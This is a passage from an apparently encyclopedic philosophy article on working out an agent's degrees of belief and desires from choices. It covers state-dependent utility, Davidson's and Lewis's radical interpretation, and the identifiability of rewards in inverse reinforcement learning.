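| 1/3 | 2/3 | 2 | 1 | 2(*x* + *y*)/3 |

The expected utility in the second row is four thirds of that in the first, whatever *x* and *y* are. So these two men would make the same choice between any two bets on the operation. Both satisfy all of Savage's conditions, and an observer who uses Savage's method would conclude that both think her chances are even. Mrs Smith might well agree to an operation with an even chance of success and refuse one with a one-in-three chance.

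Economists call utility *state-dependent* when the value of an outcome varies with the state in which it occurs, as in the second row. If we write *u*(*s*, *x*) for the utility of outcome *x* in state *s*, then an agent's choices depend only on the products *p*(*s*)*u*(*s*, *x*). We can multiply the probability of a state by some positive number, divide the utilities in that state by the same number, and rescale the probabilities so that they add up to 1, without changing any choice. The same bets also fit a Mr Smith who gives his wife one chance in a hundred of living and to whom money would be worth 99 times as much if she lived as if she died.

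According to Baccelli, the only safe conclusion from such bets is that someone gives an event a probability above zero if their choices show that they care what they get in that event. If they don't care, it doesn't follow that they give it a probability of zero. Baccelli imagines an expert on the politics of a remote country who is sure that a certain candidate will win, but regards him as such a disaster that no payment would mean anything to her if he won. She would give up nothing for a ticket that pays if he wins, so someone judging by her bets would conclude that she thinks he has no chance.

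Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane showed in 1990 that the problem can arise without any tragedy. In a simple version of their example, a dollar will buy 100 yen tomorrow in the first of two states and 200 yen in the second. Suppose a woman is indifferent between winning $1 in the first state and winning $1 in the second. If an observer assumes that a dollar is worth the same to her in both states, he will conclude that she thinks the states equally likely. But she must also be indifferent between winning 100 yen in the first state and 200 yen in the second, since each amount buys a dollar. If the observer instead assumes that a yen is worth the same to her in both states, he will conclude that she thinks the first state twice as likely as the second, with probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3. Her preferences satisfy Savage's conditions in both currencies, so the observer can't use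 those conditions to decide which currency to use.

Savage replied to Aumann that the outcomes were badly described. Mr Smith would get either "$50 and she lived" or "$50 and she died", and it is not odd to value these differently. This is true, but describing outcomes this way creates a new problem, because the theorem requires preferences among all possible acts. Some of these acts would now give Mr Smith "$50 and she lived" in the state in which she dies. Nobody could offer him such an act, and it is hard to know what it would mean for him to prefer it to another.

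Baccelli argues that Ramsey's method has the same problem. Mr Smith in the second row would be equally happy with a ticket that pays $100 if his wife lives and one that pays $100 if she dies, so the operation would pass Ramsey's test for an even event. Ramsey would not have used it, because Mr Smith obviously cares about the result. But the observer knows this because Mr Smith is her husband, not from his choices among tickets.

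### Can more evidence separate the two?

An observer who only wants to predict Mr Smith's bets can reasonably use the simpler of the two descriptions, since both predict the same bets. People sometimes dismiss the problem for this reason, but this doesn't help Mrs Smith. State-dependent utility isn't far-fetched either, since insurance economists routinely assume that the value of money to people depends on their health.

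One response is to look for signs of state-dependence in the bets themselves. Chateauneuf, Maccheroni and Zank, in *A Separation of Utility and Beliefs through Betting Consistency*, require that a sum midway in value between two others when someone bets on one event is also midway between them when he bets on another. The cautious Mr Smith would fail this test, because the sum midway in value between nothing and $100 is $50 for him if his wife lives and $25 if she dies. But the test would not detect the Mr Smith who would enjoy everything half as much, because halving every utility leaves the midpoints unchanged.

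Edi Karni and David Schmeidler add questions about imaginary situations to the evidence from bets. They ask the agent to compare lotteries with stated probabilities, whose prizes are complete outcomes such as "she lives and you have $100". Because the probabilities are stated, his answers don't depend on how likely he thinks the operation is to succeed.

Suppose Mr Smith says that the following are equally good:

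- She certainly lives and he wins nothing, or she lives and he wins $100, except for a two-in-a-million chance that she dies and he wins nothing.
- She certainly dies and he wins $100, or there is a one-in-a-million chance that she lives and he wins $100, and otherwise she dies and he wins nothing.

Suppose the outcome in which she lives and he wins $100 has a utility of 1 for him, and the outcome in which she dies and he wins nothing has a utility of 0. Winning $100 then adds two millionths if she lives and one millionth if she dies, so the money is worth twice as much to him if she lives. Since he is equally willing to bet on either result, he must think her death twice as likely as her survival, which means he gives her a 1/3 chance of living.

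The method works, but the answers don't correspond to choices that anyone could make. Nobody can let Mr Smith choose between his wife's certain survival and her certain death, and he can't act on two different opinions about the operation at once. Baccelli concluded in 2017 that any complete solution has to use preferences that go beyond choices, at least for agents who can't influence the events they bet on. Jacques Drèze had proposed a different approach for agents who can, such as an archer who bets on his own shots. Baccelli is more optimistic in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility* (2019), where he argues that the problem can be solved even for agents who have no such influence, and that some models of belief are less exposed to it than others.

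An observer who can ask Mr Smith about imaginary lotteries could also just ask him what the chances are. Asking about lotteries has an advantage, since people may find it easier to say which of two things they would prefer than to put a number on a belief. But in both cases the observer has to understand what Mr Smith says and trust him to be honest. A husband who wants to keep up his wife's hopes could mislead the observer in either way.

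### Does the agent have the beliefs that the theorem assigns?

Even if some assumption rules out state-dependent utility and leaves only one pair of probabilities and utilities, it doesn't follow that these are the agent's real degrees of belief and desires. The theorem proves only that we can describe him as maximising expected utility with those numbers. Meacham and Weisberg point out that we can also describe the machine at a bank as a human teller with a tireless work ethic, although that description is false.

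In the main example, Sherlock Holmes starts out maximising expected utility. Then a blow to the head gives him all the beliefs and desires of his enemy Moriarty without changing his preferences, and so without changing his behaviour. He is now confident that one plan would endanger Irene Adler, and he very much wants her to be in danger, yet he chooses the plan that keeps her safe. The theorem assigns him the same probabilities and utilities as before, although they no longer match his beliefs and desires.

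Davidson and others who think that there is no more to having a belief than what the best interpretation would find have a good reason to say that this story makes no sense. If Holmes protects Adler at every opportunity and always will, what could make it true that he wants her to be in danger? Meacham and Weisberg answer that this objection relies on an assumption about how beliefs and desires are tied to preferences, which is not part of the theorem. I think they are right about the logic, though their example is less persuasive than their conclusion. The altered Holmes is easy to imagine because we imagine him having Moriarty's thoughts, and those thoughts would ordinarily show up in something he said or did.

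Meacham and Weisberg also give more ordinary evidence that beliefs do more than guide choices. Many people who know that cockroaches are harmless would rather leave the room than brush one off the desk. An observer who saw only their choices might conclude that they think cockroaches are dangerous. Since beliefs are also connected with fear, anger, memory and perception, Meacham and Weisberg see no reason why preference alone should determine what someone believes.

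Lina Eriksson and Alan Hájek made a similar point in 2007 by imagining a Zen monk who has opinions about how likely things are but no longer prefers anything to anything else. His choices would fit every set of probabilities equally well. We could try to identify his degrees of belief as the ones that would guide him if he began to care about something, but learning to care might also change what he believed. To rule that out, we would already need to know what he believes now. Eriksson and Hájek suggested treating degrees of belief as a basic notion instead of defining them in terms of preferences.

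In 2000, Lyle Zynda asked why we should say that a person's real degrees of belief are probabilities, when other numbers can describe his choices just as well. Suppose a man gives rain a probability of 0.25 and dry weather 0.75. If we multiply each number by 9 and add 1, we get 3.25 and 7.75. These are not probabilities, because the scale now runs from 1 to 10 and the two numbers add up to 11. To describe his choices with them, we multiply the new number for each state by the utility of what an option would give him in that state, add up the results, and subtract the sum of the utilities. For a ticket that pays $100 if it rains, this gives 325 − 100, or 225, which is nine times its expected utility of 25. The same is true of every option, so if he maximises expected utility, he also maximises this quantity.

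*Realism and representations in decision theory* discusses Zynda's example and when two such descriptions are only different ways of saying the same thing. In this case they plausibly are, because the new numbers put events in the same order as the old ones and a simple rule converts each into the other. They seem to differ no more than degrees Fahrenheit and Celsius do. But in one description of Mr Smith, he thinks his wife is as likely to live as to die, and in the other he thinks she will probably die, so no change of units could reconcile them.

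These objections do the most damage to people who expect the theorem to explain what belief is, or to prove that people have degrees of belief that obey the laws of probability. Bradley distinguishes the problem of justifying claims about rational belief and desire from the problem of measuring them, and reads Ramsey as solving the second. Someone who uses a mercury thermometer assumes, rather than proves, that temperature exists and that mercury expands evenly as it gets warmer, and then uses the height of the column to find out how warm the room is. Similarly, someone who uses Ramsey's method assumes that a person has degrees of belief and desires that combine in a certain way to produce choices, and uses the choices to find out how strong those beliefs and desires are. If the assumption is badly wrong, as it may be for people who are afraid of cockroaches, the measurement will be badly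 wrong too.

### What an observer still has to assume about goals

Ramsey's method looks like a counterexample to Hempel's thesis, because the observer starts without knowing how likely the man thinks rain is or how much he values any sum of money, and learns both from the man's choices alone.

The observer does assume that $100 is worth as much to the man after heads as after tails, and as much in the rain as in dry weather. This is an assumption about the form of the man's goals. It requires only that the value of a prize not depend on the event that brings it, and leaves open what he wants and how much he wants it. Without something like it, as Mr Smith shows, even a complete record of the man's choices among bets would fit almost any beliefs. So a weaker version of the thesis still holds, in which an observer need not know any particular goal beforehand but must know something about how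 the agent's goals are related to the events in question.

The observer could instead make an assumption about beliefs. If he knew that Mr Smith accepted the hospital's figure of one survival in three, Mr Smith's willingness to bet equally on either result would show that money would be worth twice as much to him if his wife lived as if she died. Mosteller and Nogee did this when they took the odds as known, and it fits Hempel's idea that beliefs and desires depend on each other.

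The assumption about goals is nearly always harmless for small bets on coin tosses. It is much riskier for illnesses, wars and elections, where we often want an expert's opinion, because experts tend to care about the outcome. An observer may then need to know the expert's circumstances, or to ask her questions as well as offer her bets.

Even the bets involve words, as Davidson noticed about his own experiments, since the observer has to explain to the man that a ticket pays $100 "if it rains". *Problems of Rationality* (Davidson 2004) sets out a theory, drawing on Ramsey and on Richard Jeffrey's later version of decision theory, for working out what the subject's words mean along with his degrees of belief and desires.

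## Working out belief, desire and meaning from one body of evidence

The man with the rain ticket was equally happy with $18, from which the observer worked out that he gave rain a probability of 0.25. But suppose he doesn't count drizzle as rain. Then 0.25 is his probability for something heavier, and he may give rain in the observer's sense a probability of 0.4. His choices would be as consistent as before, but the observer would have mistaken his probability for heavier rain for his probability for any rain. Ramsey's method works only if the observer knows what the tickets mean to the person choosing.

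Davidson's interpreter has the opposite problem, because the interpreter relies on speakers' honesty to find out which sentences they hold true. In "A Unified Theory of Thought, Meaning, and Action", an essay in *Problems of Rationality*, Davidson accepts that this assumes a lot about a speaker's intentions and values.

So each thesis needs the other. Anyone who follows Hempel and tests beliefs and goals in pairs, using options described in words, assumes what the words mean, while anyone who follows Davidson and works out beliefs and meanings together assumes what the speaker's goals are. Hempel's thesis depends a little less on Davidson's than the reverse, because an observer can watch a commuter pick up an umbrella, or an ape look at a haystack, without relying on words. But nobody can use speech as evidence of belief without assuming something about what the speaker is trying to do.

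Davidson had another reason for combining the two problems. To interpret words for things that nobody can point at, an interpreter needs to know what the speaker treats as evidence for what. If the woman at the pond becomes less confident of "Tavi" when she notices that a bird has a white bill, she probably isn't using the word to cover coots. The interpreter needs decision theory to measure her confidence, but he can't apply it unless he already understands her. Davidson concluded that neither decision theory nor a theory of meaning could come first, and that an interpreter needs a single theory of belief, desire and meaning.

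### Preferring a sentence true

The evidence for Davidson's unified theory consists of facts about which sentences an agent would rather have true and which events cause these preferences. The interpreter doesn't need to know what the sentences mean to discover the preferences, much as a waiter can learn which of two dishes a foreign guest wants by watching her point at the menu.

Ramsey's method won't work on such evidence, because it relies on gambles. A gamble connects an event, such as a coin landing heads, with a prize, and an interpreter can't tell that a sentence describes such a connection until he understands a good deal of the language. Davidson therefore turned to Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, which has no separate category of gambles. Jeffrey assigned a probability and a *desirability* to every proposition, whether it describes an action, an outcome or the weather. A proposition's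 desirability is roughly how much a person would welcome the news that it is true.

Davidson replaced Jeffrey's propositions with sentences. If an agent is certain that *s* and *t* are not both true, and gives at least one of them some chance of being true, then, writing *p* for probability and *d* for desirability,

*d*(*s* or *t*) = [*p*(*s*)*d*(*s*) + *p*(*t*)*d*(*t*)] / [*p*(*s*) + *p*(*t*)].

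The desirability of "*s* or *t*" is thus an average of the desirabilities of the two ways it could be true, weighted by how likely the agent thinks each is. Suppose a woman has applied for a job and is sure that one of three things will happen.

| Result | Probability | Desirability |
|---|---|---|
| She gets a full-time post | 0.2 | 2 |
| She gets a part-time post | 0.4 | 0 |
| She gets nothing | 0.4 | −1 |

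The desirability of "I get a post" is (0.2 × 2 + 0.4 × 0)/(0.2 + 0.4), or about 0.67. The desirability of "I get a post or I don't" is 0, since she learns nothing from it. Jeffrey gave every logical truth a desirability of 0 for this reason.

It follows that a sentence and its negation can't both be good news. If getting a post is better than no news, getting nothing must be worse, and the two must balance once she weights them by their probabilities. The interpreter can therefore turn the formula around and calculate probabilities from desirabilities:

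*p*(*s*) = 1 / [1 − *d*(*s*)/*d*(not *s*)].

For "I get nothing", this gives 1/(1 + 1/0.67), which is 0.4, as in the table.

The interpreter starts with preferences and no numbers, but he can use them to compare some probabilities. Suppose the applicant would be equally pleased to learn that her brother is coming to visit or that her sister is, but would be more upset to learn that her sister isn't coming than that her brother isn't. She must have been counting on her sister more, so she thinks her sister's visit is more likely. With enough such comparisons, and some assumptions about how rich her preferences are, the interpreter can build a numerical scale.

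### How preferences reveal the word for "not both"

These calculations use "or" and "not", but the interpreter doesn't yet know which of the applicant's words have those meanings. To solve this, Davidson looked for a single connective that can be used to define all the others. Logicians call it the *Sheffer stroke* and write it "|". The sentence "*s* | *t*" means that *s* and *t* are not both true. "*s* | *s*" therefore means "not *s*", and "(*s* | *t*) | (*s* | *t*)" means "*s* and *t*".

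Suppose the applicant often joins sentences with the word "nar". The interpreter forms a long sentence out of any two sentences *t* and *u*:

(*t* nar *u*) nar ((*t* nar *u*) nar (*t* nar *u*)).

If "nar" is the Sheffer stroke, this is a logical truth, because it means that "*t* nar *u*" and its negation are not both true. The interpreter then checks the speaker's preferences for a pattern: for any sentence *s*, she must not prefer both *s* and "*s* nar *s*" to the long sentence, or prefer the long sentence to both. This is the rule that a sentence and its negation can't both be good news or both be bad news. Other meanings for "nar" would not produce the pattern.

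| If "nar" meant | "*s* nar *s*" would mean | The long sentence would mean | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| not both | not *s* | a logical truth | the pattern holds |
| and | *s* | *t* and *u* | it fails whenever she prefers *s* to "*t* and *u*" |
| or | *s* | *t* or *u* | it fails whenever she prefers *s* to "*t* or *u*" |
| neither … nor | not *s* | a contradiction | she has nothing to compare, since Jeffrey's theory gives contradictions no desirability |

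Davidson added that the desirability of "*s* nar *s*" must vary with *s*, which excludes words that would make every such sentence a logical truth. He claimed that if "nar" is a logical connective and passes these tests, it must be the Sheffer stroke. An earlier version of this step failed, and Rabinowicz (2002) recounts in *Preference Logic and Radical Interpretation* how a meeting with the logician Stig Kanger led Davidson to change it.

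The interpreter doesn't need a common word for "not both", which few languages have. Once he has found any expression with that meaning, he can identify the other logical connectives by comparison. For instance, if the applicant always finds "bo *s*" exactly as desirable as "*s* nar *s*", then "bo" means "not".

### From probabilities to meanings

The interpreter can now use Jeffrey's method to find how probable and how desirable the applicant thinks each sentence is, even though he can't yet translate any of them. He next looks at how the sentences she accepts are logically related. Someone who accepts both "*a* is *b*" and "*a* is tall" should accept "*b* is tall", and this helps him find the word for identity. From similar patterns, he can identify words like "all" and "some" and see how her sentences divide into names and predicates.

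Next, he compares the probabilities she gives to sentences with what is happening around her. If she gives a sentence a high probability when the coffee is ready and a low one when it isn't, he can tentatively take it to mean that the coffee is ready. For words further from observation, such as the name of an illness, he looks at how much her confidence in one sentence depends on another. He needs degrees of belief for this, because a list of the sentences she holds true wouldn't show how strongly she takes a rash or a fever to support a diagnosis.

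Davidson called the theory a conceptual exercise, meant to show that an interpreter could in principle work out a speaker's beliefs, desires and meanings together without first assuming detailed knowledge of any of them. He didn't claim that anyone learns a language this way. Much of the theory is only a sketch, and he admitted that his account of the norms that guide interpretation was in places crude or too rigid.

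### What the theory leaves open

Jeffrey's theory doesn't fix probabilities and desirabilities as tightly as Ramsey's or Savage's. The applicant's preferences fit at least two descriptions:

| Result | Probability (first) | Desirability (first) | Probability (second) | Desirability (second) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-time post | 0.2 | 2 | 0.4 | 1 |
| Part-time post | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Nothing | 0.4 | −1 | 0.2 | −2 |

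For each result, the probability multiplied by the desirability is the same in both descriptions. Both descriptions rank every combination of the three results in the same order, so no preference among those combinations could support one description over the other. Yet in the first description she thinks getting nothing is twice as likely as getting the full-time post, and in the second she thinks it is half as likely. Other descriptions that fit her preferences put her probability of getting nothing anywhere between 0 and 0.6.

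Davidson thought this looseness was appropriate because it resembles one he had already accepted in interpretation, where an interpreter can assign different meanings to a speaker's words by adjusting the beliefs he attributes to her. In the same essay, he compared the looseness in interpretation to the choice between grams and ounces. The comparison doesn't suit the applicant, because an adviser deciding whether to prepare her for disappointment would care a great deal which description was true.

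Still, the descriptions can differ only in limited ways. To get from the first description to the second, we multiply each probability by 1 plus half the desirability and divide each desirability by the same number. If she finds two sentences equally desirable, their probabilities are multiplied by the same number, so the more likely one stays more likely. A sentence she is certain of is no news to her, so its desirability is 0 and its probability doesn't change. This helps Davidson, because when the coffee is plainly ready, she is almost certain that it is, and all the descriptions agree. They disagree most about important matters she is unsure about.

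### Can anyone see which sentence she prefers?

The theory also needs its evidence to be available before any interpretation, but it is hard to say how the interpreter would observe such a preference. He might show the applicant two cards with a sentence on each and let her point to one. But she has to understand that he is offering to make one of the sentences true and believe that he can. If she thinks he is asking which sentence is already true, her pointing will express a belief. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson raise this puzzle in a footnote to *Radical Interpretation and Decision Theory* but do not pursue it.

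Davidson answered, in another essay in the same book, that an interpreter who used the wrong test would find no intelligible pattern in the results. He seems to be right about the case where the misunderstanding concerns belief. If the applicant always pointed to the sentence she thought more likely, she would choose a logical truth over "I get nothing" and also over the negation of "I get nothing". She couldn't prefer the logical truth to both, since a sentence and its negation can't both be bad news. The interpreter would find no word that behaved like the Sheffer stroke, and he could conclude that she wasn't choosing by preference.

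The interpreter would not notice another misunderstanding, in which she thinks she is supposed to point to the sentence she wants to rule out. He would then read all her preferences backwards, but they would still fit the pattern, because it is the same for good and bad news. He would even get her probabilities right, since the formula for them uses only the ratio of two desirabilities, which doesn't change when both are reversed. He would learn what she thinks her chances are but conclude that she dreads getting the job. To discover his mistake, he would have to assume something about what job applicants want, or find out what she took her pointing to mean.

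Rabinowicz considers Davidson's project very ambitious and its viability "strongly questionable". The preferences Davidson uses are at least easier to recognise than particular beliefs, but they still depend on assumptions about the agent's aims.

### Lewis starts from physical facts

In *Radical Interpretation*, Lewis (1974) avoided the question of what an interpreter could observe. He imagined someone who knows every physical fact about a man called Karl, including how his body moves, what light and sound reach him, and how he would respond if things were different. The task is to work out from these facts what Karl believes, wants and means. Lewis wanted to know how the physical facts determine the rest, and the all-knowing interpreter is only a device for posing that question, not part of a practical method. For this reason, Byrne denies that Lewis shared the view Byrne attributes to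 Davidson, on which beliefs depend on what an ideal interpreter would judge.

Lewis listed six constraints, which he took from common-sense ideas about people:

| Constraint | What a correct account of Karl must do |
|---|---|
| Charity | give him the beliefs and desires he ought to have, allowing for his evidence and training |
| Rationalization | give him beliefs and desires that provide good reasons for how he moves |
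| Truthfulness | fit his part in a convention of uttering sentences only when they are true |
| Generativity | assign meanings to his sentences by a finite and fairly simple set of rules |
| Manifestation | let what he is disposed to say normally reveal what he believes |
| Triangle | give him the same beliefs and desires whether we state them in his words or in ours |

Lewis's charity allows more error than a rule that counts true beliefs. We should attribute to Karl the mistakes we would have made with his evidence. If the woman at the pond grew up where everybody took coots for ducks, Lewis's interpreter has no reason to interpret "tavi" differently to avoid attributing that mistake to her.

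Lewis then compared different orders in which an interpreter could work out Karl's beliefs, desires and meanings. He based the first on what Davidson had written by then. The interpreter provisionally assumes that Karl has sensible beliefs, uses them to identify occasions when Karl might want to deceive, and notes which sentences Karl seems to believe on other occasions. The interpreter then works out what those sentences mean and adjusts the beliefs, finds desires that explain what Karl does, and repeats the process if the results have changed.

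Lewis preferred that the interpreter first work out all of Karl's beliefs and desires from his evidence and everything he does, treating speech as just more bodily movement, and only then ask what Karl's words mean. He thought that Davidson's order paid too little attention to what people show they believe by acting, and that beliefs and meanings might remain badly underdetermined if one solved for them separately from the rest. If Lewis's own order also lost information, the interpreter could solve for everything at once.

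Lewis's preferred order is consistent with Hempel's thesis, since beliefs and desires together still have to fit Karl's behaviour. But it conflicts with Davidson's, because Lewis identifies beliefs before meanings.

The conflict is smaller than it looks. Lewis's example is a language in which people shout "Ionlay!" when there is a lion about. To explain why Karl shouts this, the interpreter has to attribute to him, in the first step, a desire not to shout it unless a lion is present, a belief that others have the same desire, and a belief that they expect a lion when they hear it. Anyone who knows this already knows roughly what the word means. So the interpreter can find these beliefs without translating Karl, but not without discovering how Karl and his neighbours use the word.

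Lewis accepted some indeterminacy. Several grammars may give the same meanings to whole sentences, and when no account fits all the constraints perfectly, different compromises may be equally good, for example when a compulsive thief has confused desires. But he held as a matter of faith, which he called his credo, that two accounts could not differ about Karl's beliefs or desires and both fit perfectly. If someone proved that they could, he said, this would only show that "we have not yet found all the constraints".

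### A trilemma about representation theorems

Hattiangadi and Stefánsson argue that decision theory can't do what Davidson and Lewis need from it. They assume that there is a fact about what an agent, whom they call Karla, believes and wants. If the physical facts and the constraints fit several accounts of her and only one is true, interpretation has failed. They argue that anyone who relies on an existing representation theorem faces one of three problems:

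- The theorem leaves her beliefs underdetermined.
- It demands more of her preferences than any real person could satisfy.
- It uses information that no interpreter could get from physical facts.

Jeffrey's theorem has the first problem, as the example of the applicant shows. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson add that the problem also affects meaning. Suppose one description gives Karla a probability of 0.6 for one sentence and 0.4 for another, while a second description reverses the numbers. If she holds true whatever she thinks more likely than not, she holds a different sentence true under each description. An interpreter who tries to assign meanings that make the sentences she holds true actually true will then reach two different accounts of what her words mean, depending on the description.

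They overstate how widely the problem applies. In their main example, the interpreter can't tell whether Karla thinks it more likely that it will snow in London and she will have a successful career, or that it will snow in Copenhagen and she will have one. But if she doesn't care where it snows, the two are equally desirable, and the interpreter can use Jeffrey's theory to work out which she thinks more likely. The example works only if she cares where it snows. The problem still arises in many cases, because the beliefs people most want to know about are often about things the believer cares about.

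Savage's theorem has the second problem because it requires preferences among impossible acts, like those in Mr Smith's case. A later version of the theorem needs only two acts that have the same result whatever happens. Even so, if Karla thinks that a meteorite might wipe out humanity, she has to consider an act that would have the same result after the impact as in a world where humanity survives another 200,000 years. It is hard to believe that she must have an opinion about this before she can have any beliefs.

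James Joyce supplemented Jeffrey's theory with facts about which of two propositions an agent is more confident of. This fixes the probabilities, but an interpreter who knew those facts would already have much of what he was looking for. Bradley added preferences among conditionals. For example, someone might rather learn that there will be white wine if dinner is chicken than that there will be beer if dinner is beef. An observer can offer Karla a choice between chicken with wine and beef with beer, but no choice between meals would reveal which *conditional* she prefers. Presenting the conditionals as sentences doesn't help either, because Davidson's Sheffer stroke can't define "if" in this sense.

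A further objection applies only to Davidson. Rabinowicz noticed that Jeffrey's theorem assumes a larger infinity of propositions than there are sentences in any language, so Davidson can't simply replace the propositions with sentences.

### Does interpretation need a theorem?

Elliott argues in *Radical Misinterpretation* that the trilemma does not apply to Lewis, who never said that preferences alone determine what someone believes. Elliott also distinguishes what a decision theory requires from what its theorem requires. A person can choose exactly as Jeffrey's theory says while having preferences about only a few things. The theorem assumes infinitely many propositions to make the proof work. Because the theorems produce a unique answer only under unrealistic conditions, Elliott concludes, contrary to a common reading of them, that we should expect preferences not to settle what someone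 believes.

Elliott also objects to reading preferences from choices. Suppose Karl is cycling toward another cyclist who is on the wrong side of the path. He would rather change lanes than carry on and let the other cyclist go round him, and he would rather carry on than stop. To test the second preference, we might take away the option of changing lanes and see what he does. But if Karl finds he can't change lanes, he may suspect the other cyclist can't either, and so he may stop. Taking away the option has changed his beliefs, so his choice no longer shows what he preferred before. Davidson's cards have the same weakness, since offering to make "I get the full-time post" true might well change what the applicant thinks of her chances.

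On Elliott's reading, Lewis uses evidence as well as choices, because choices alone don't settle what someone believes and wants. Suppose the applicant has watched fifty earlier candidates, of whom twenty got nothing. Someone who learns from experience in a normal way would put her own chance of getting nothing near 0.4, which favours the first description. This way of separating the two descriptions relies on an assumption about which beliefs are reasonable on her evidence. Watching what she does after learning more wouldn't be enough by itself, because both descriptions also imply the same behaviour then.

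Hattiangadi and Stefánsson reply that the interpreter would first have to know how the subject understood what she saw and what she already believed. Elliott answers that the interpreter works out the subject's experiences, beliefs and desires together, because whether a brain state counts as the experience of seeing something round depends partly on what usually causes it and partly on the beliefs and actions it leads to. This answers the charge of circularity, but it doesn't show that the interpreter will be left with only one account of the subject, and Elliott notes that Lewis offered no proof of that.

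Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, said that he had stated the problem in an "unduly individualistic way". On his revised view, Karl can believe himself a fool even though this belief isn't part of the best explanation of his own behaviour, if he is in an inner state that plays the role of that belief in most people. An interpreter then needs to know about other people and about Karl's inner states, which is much more than the behaviour that Hempel and Davidson had in mind.

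### Williams's three layers

In *The Metaphysics of Representation*, Robert Williams (2021) keeps Lewis's plan of explaining meaning by thought, but adds a more basic layer of perceptions and intentions. He thinks perceptions represent things in a similar way to the metal strip in a thermostat, which represents the room's temperature because its function is to bend in response to it. Beliefs and desires come next, and the correct account of them is the one that makes the agent most rational, given what she perceives and does. Language comes last and gets its meaning from thought through conventions.

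By "rational" Williams means responding well to evidence as well as being consistent. An interpreter who required only consistency couldn't rule out that an ordinary woman has almost no confidence in, and no interest in, anything beyond her immediate surroundings. Williams rules this out because it would make her respond badly to her evidence. His requirement is stronger than any in Jeffrey's theory, and it offers a way to choose between the two descriptions of the applicant. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson mention an argument by Hattiangadi that this constraint still leaves beliefs and desires underdetermined.

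Elliott disagrees with Williams on two points. First, Lewis thought that common sense expects people to be only roughly rational, so an account that makes Karl as rational as possible may overstate how rational he is. Second, Williams needs to know what options an agent has before he works out her beliefs, but what she regards as an option depends on what she believes. Elliott would work out both together and use her evidence to rule out strange results, such as that she always thinks there is only one thing she can do.

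Williams's account also allows a creature to have complicated beliefs without a language. In *Reply to Critics*, Williams (2021) imagines one that watches sheep enter a pen, remembers each of them, and shuts the gate after the eleventh. If it keeps adjusting the number it wants in the pen as its flock changes, he would say it believes there are eleven sheep there. With a much better memory, it could have beliefs about much larger numbers. He thinks language matters because it lets people store and share their thoughts, and because two people's use of the same word gives an interpreter some reason to assign them the same concept. So even though Williams explains meaning in terms of belief, an interpreter who ignored a speaker's words could still get some of her beliefs wrong.

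## Inferring beliefs and rewards from behaviour in formal models of agents

The creature that shuts the gate after the eleventh sheep has to act in several steps, and each step changes the situation it faces next. A bet is simpler, because it is over once the person has chosen a ticket. To describe behaviour that unfolds over time, economists and computer scientists use a *Markov decision process*. It has five parts:

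- the states that the world can be in
- the actions that the agent can take
- transition probabilities, written *p*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*), for how likely action *a* in state *s* is to lead to state *s*′
- a reward function *r*(*s*, *a*), which gives the value to the agent of taking action *a* in state *s*
- a discount factor *γ*, between 0 and 1, for how much a reward counts if it comes one step later

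"Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. The agent tries to maximise its expected total reward, with each reward multiplied by *γ* for every step of delay. Rawat and Rust give the standard equation for *V*(*s*), the best total that the agent can expect from state *s*:

*V*(*s*) = the maximum over *a* of [*r*(*s*, *a*) + *γ* Σ *p*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*)*V*(*s*′)], where the sum is over all next states *s*′.

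The best action is the one with the highest sum of immediate reward and expected discounted value of the next state. The agent's policy is a rule that gives its action, or the probability of each action, in each state. If the transition probabilities are the agent's own, they are its beliefs about what its actions will do, and the reward function describes its goals.

Suppose a courier has to get a parcel across a frozen stream. She can walk over the ice, which takes one step and succeeds with probability *p*, but if the ice breaks she loses the parcel. Or she can use the bridge, which takes two steps and never fails. Delivering the parcel is worth 10 to her, nothing else matters to her, and the discount factor *γ* is 0.9. The expected value of crossing the ice is then 10*p*, and the value of using the bridge is 0.9 × 10 = 9.

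If we know her beliefs and goals, we can work out what she will do, which computer scientists call *planning*. For example, if she puts *p* at 0.95, she will cross the ice, because 9.5 is more than 9. If we know her beliefs and see her cross the ice, we can try to work out what she wants, which is *inverse reinforcement learning*. And if we know that she only wants to deliver the parcel, we can infer from her crossing that she puts *p* at 0.9 or more. Researchers solved a problem of this last kind when they inferred tennis players' beliefs from their serves.

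### Many rewards fit one policy

Inverse reinforcement learning has practical uses. Rawat and Rust describe a Google Maps project that estimated from 110 million trips how travellers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, and used the result to recommend better routes. They also describe economists who estimated Danish car buyers' preferences to predict the effects of cutting Denmark's tax on new cars. The tax had long been among the highest in the world, so the economists could not look up how people had behaved under a lower one.

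Predictions like these require more than a reward function that fits the behaviour seen so far. But even an observer who knows an agent's policy exactly and all the transition probabilities can't in general recover the reward function.

Some of the ambiguity is harmless, because rewards, like utilities, have no natural zero or unit. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a reward that is the same everywhere is more troublesome, because it makes every policy equally good. It therefore fits whatever the courier does, and further observation cannot rule it out.

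Other ambiguities concern what the agent actually wants. Andrew Ng and colleagues showed in 1999 that one can take any function *Υ* that assigns a number to each state, add the *shaping term*

*γΥ*(*s*′) − *Υ*(*s*)

to the reward for moving from *s* to *s*′, and leave the best policy unchanged. For example, let *Υ* be 5 for the bridge and 0 everywhere else. The courier now gets an extra 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 for reaching the bridge and loses 5 for leaving it. Going by the bridge is worth 4.5 + 0.9 × (10 − 5) = 9, exactly as before. In general, whatever the agent gains by arriving in a state, it loses by leaving one step later, after discounting. All that remains is *Υ* for the state it started in, which it can't do anything about.

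An observer can't distinguish a courier who only wants to deliver parcels from one who also likes reaching bridges and dislikes leaving them.

### When a second environment settles the reward

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out exactly which rewards fit a given policy when the agent chooses partly at random. Such an agent takes each action with a probability proportional to exp(*Q*/*λ*), where *Q* is the value of taking that action and then following the same policy, and *λ* measures how random the agent is. The randomness helps an observer, because how often the agent takes each action shows how much better one is than another, while an agent that always takes the best action shows only which one is best. For example, if a courier crosses a river by the bridge about 2.7 times as often as over the ice, the value of taking the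 bridge is higher by *λ*.

If *π*(*a* | *s*) is the probability that the agent takes action *a* in state *s*, the rewards that fit are

*r*(*s*, *a*) = *λ* log *π*(*a* | *s*) + *v*(*s*) − *γ* Σ *p*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*)*v*(*s*′),

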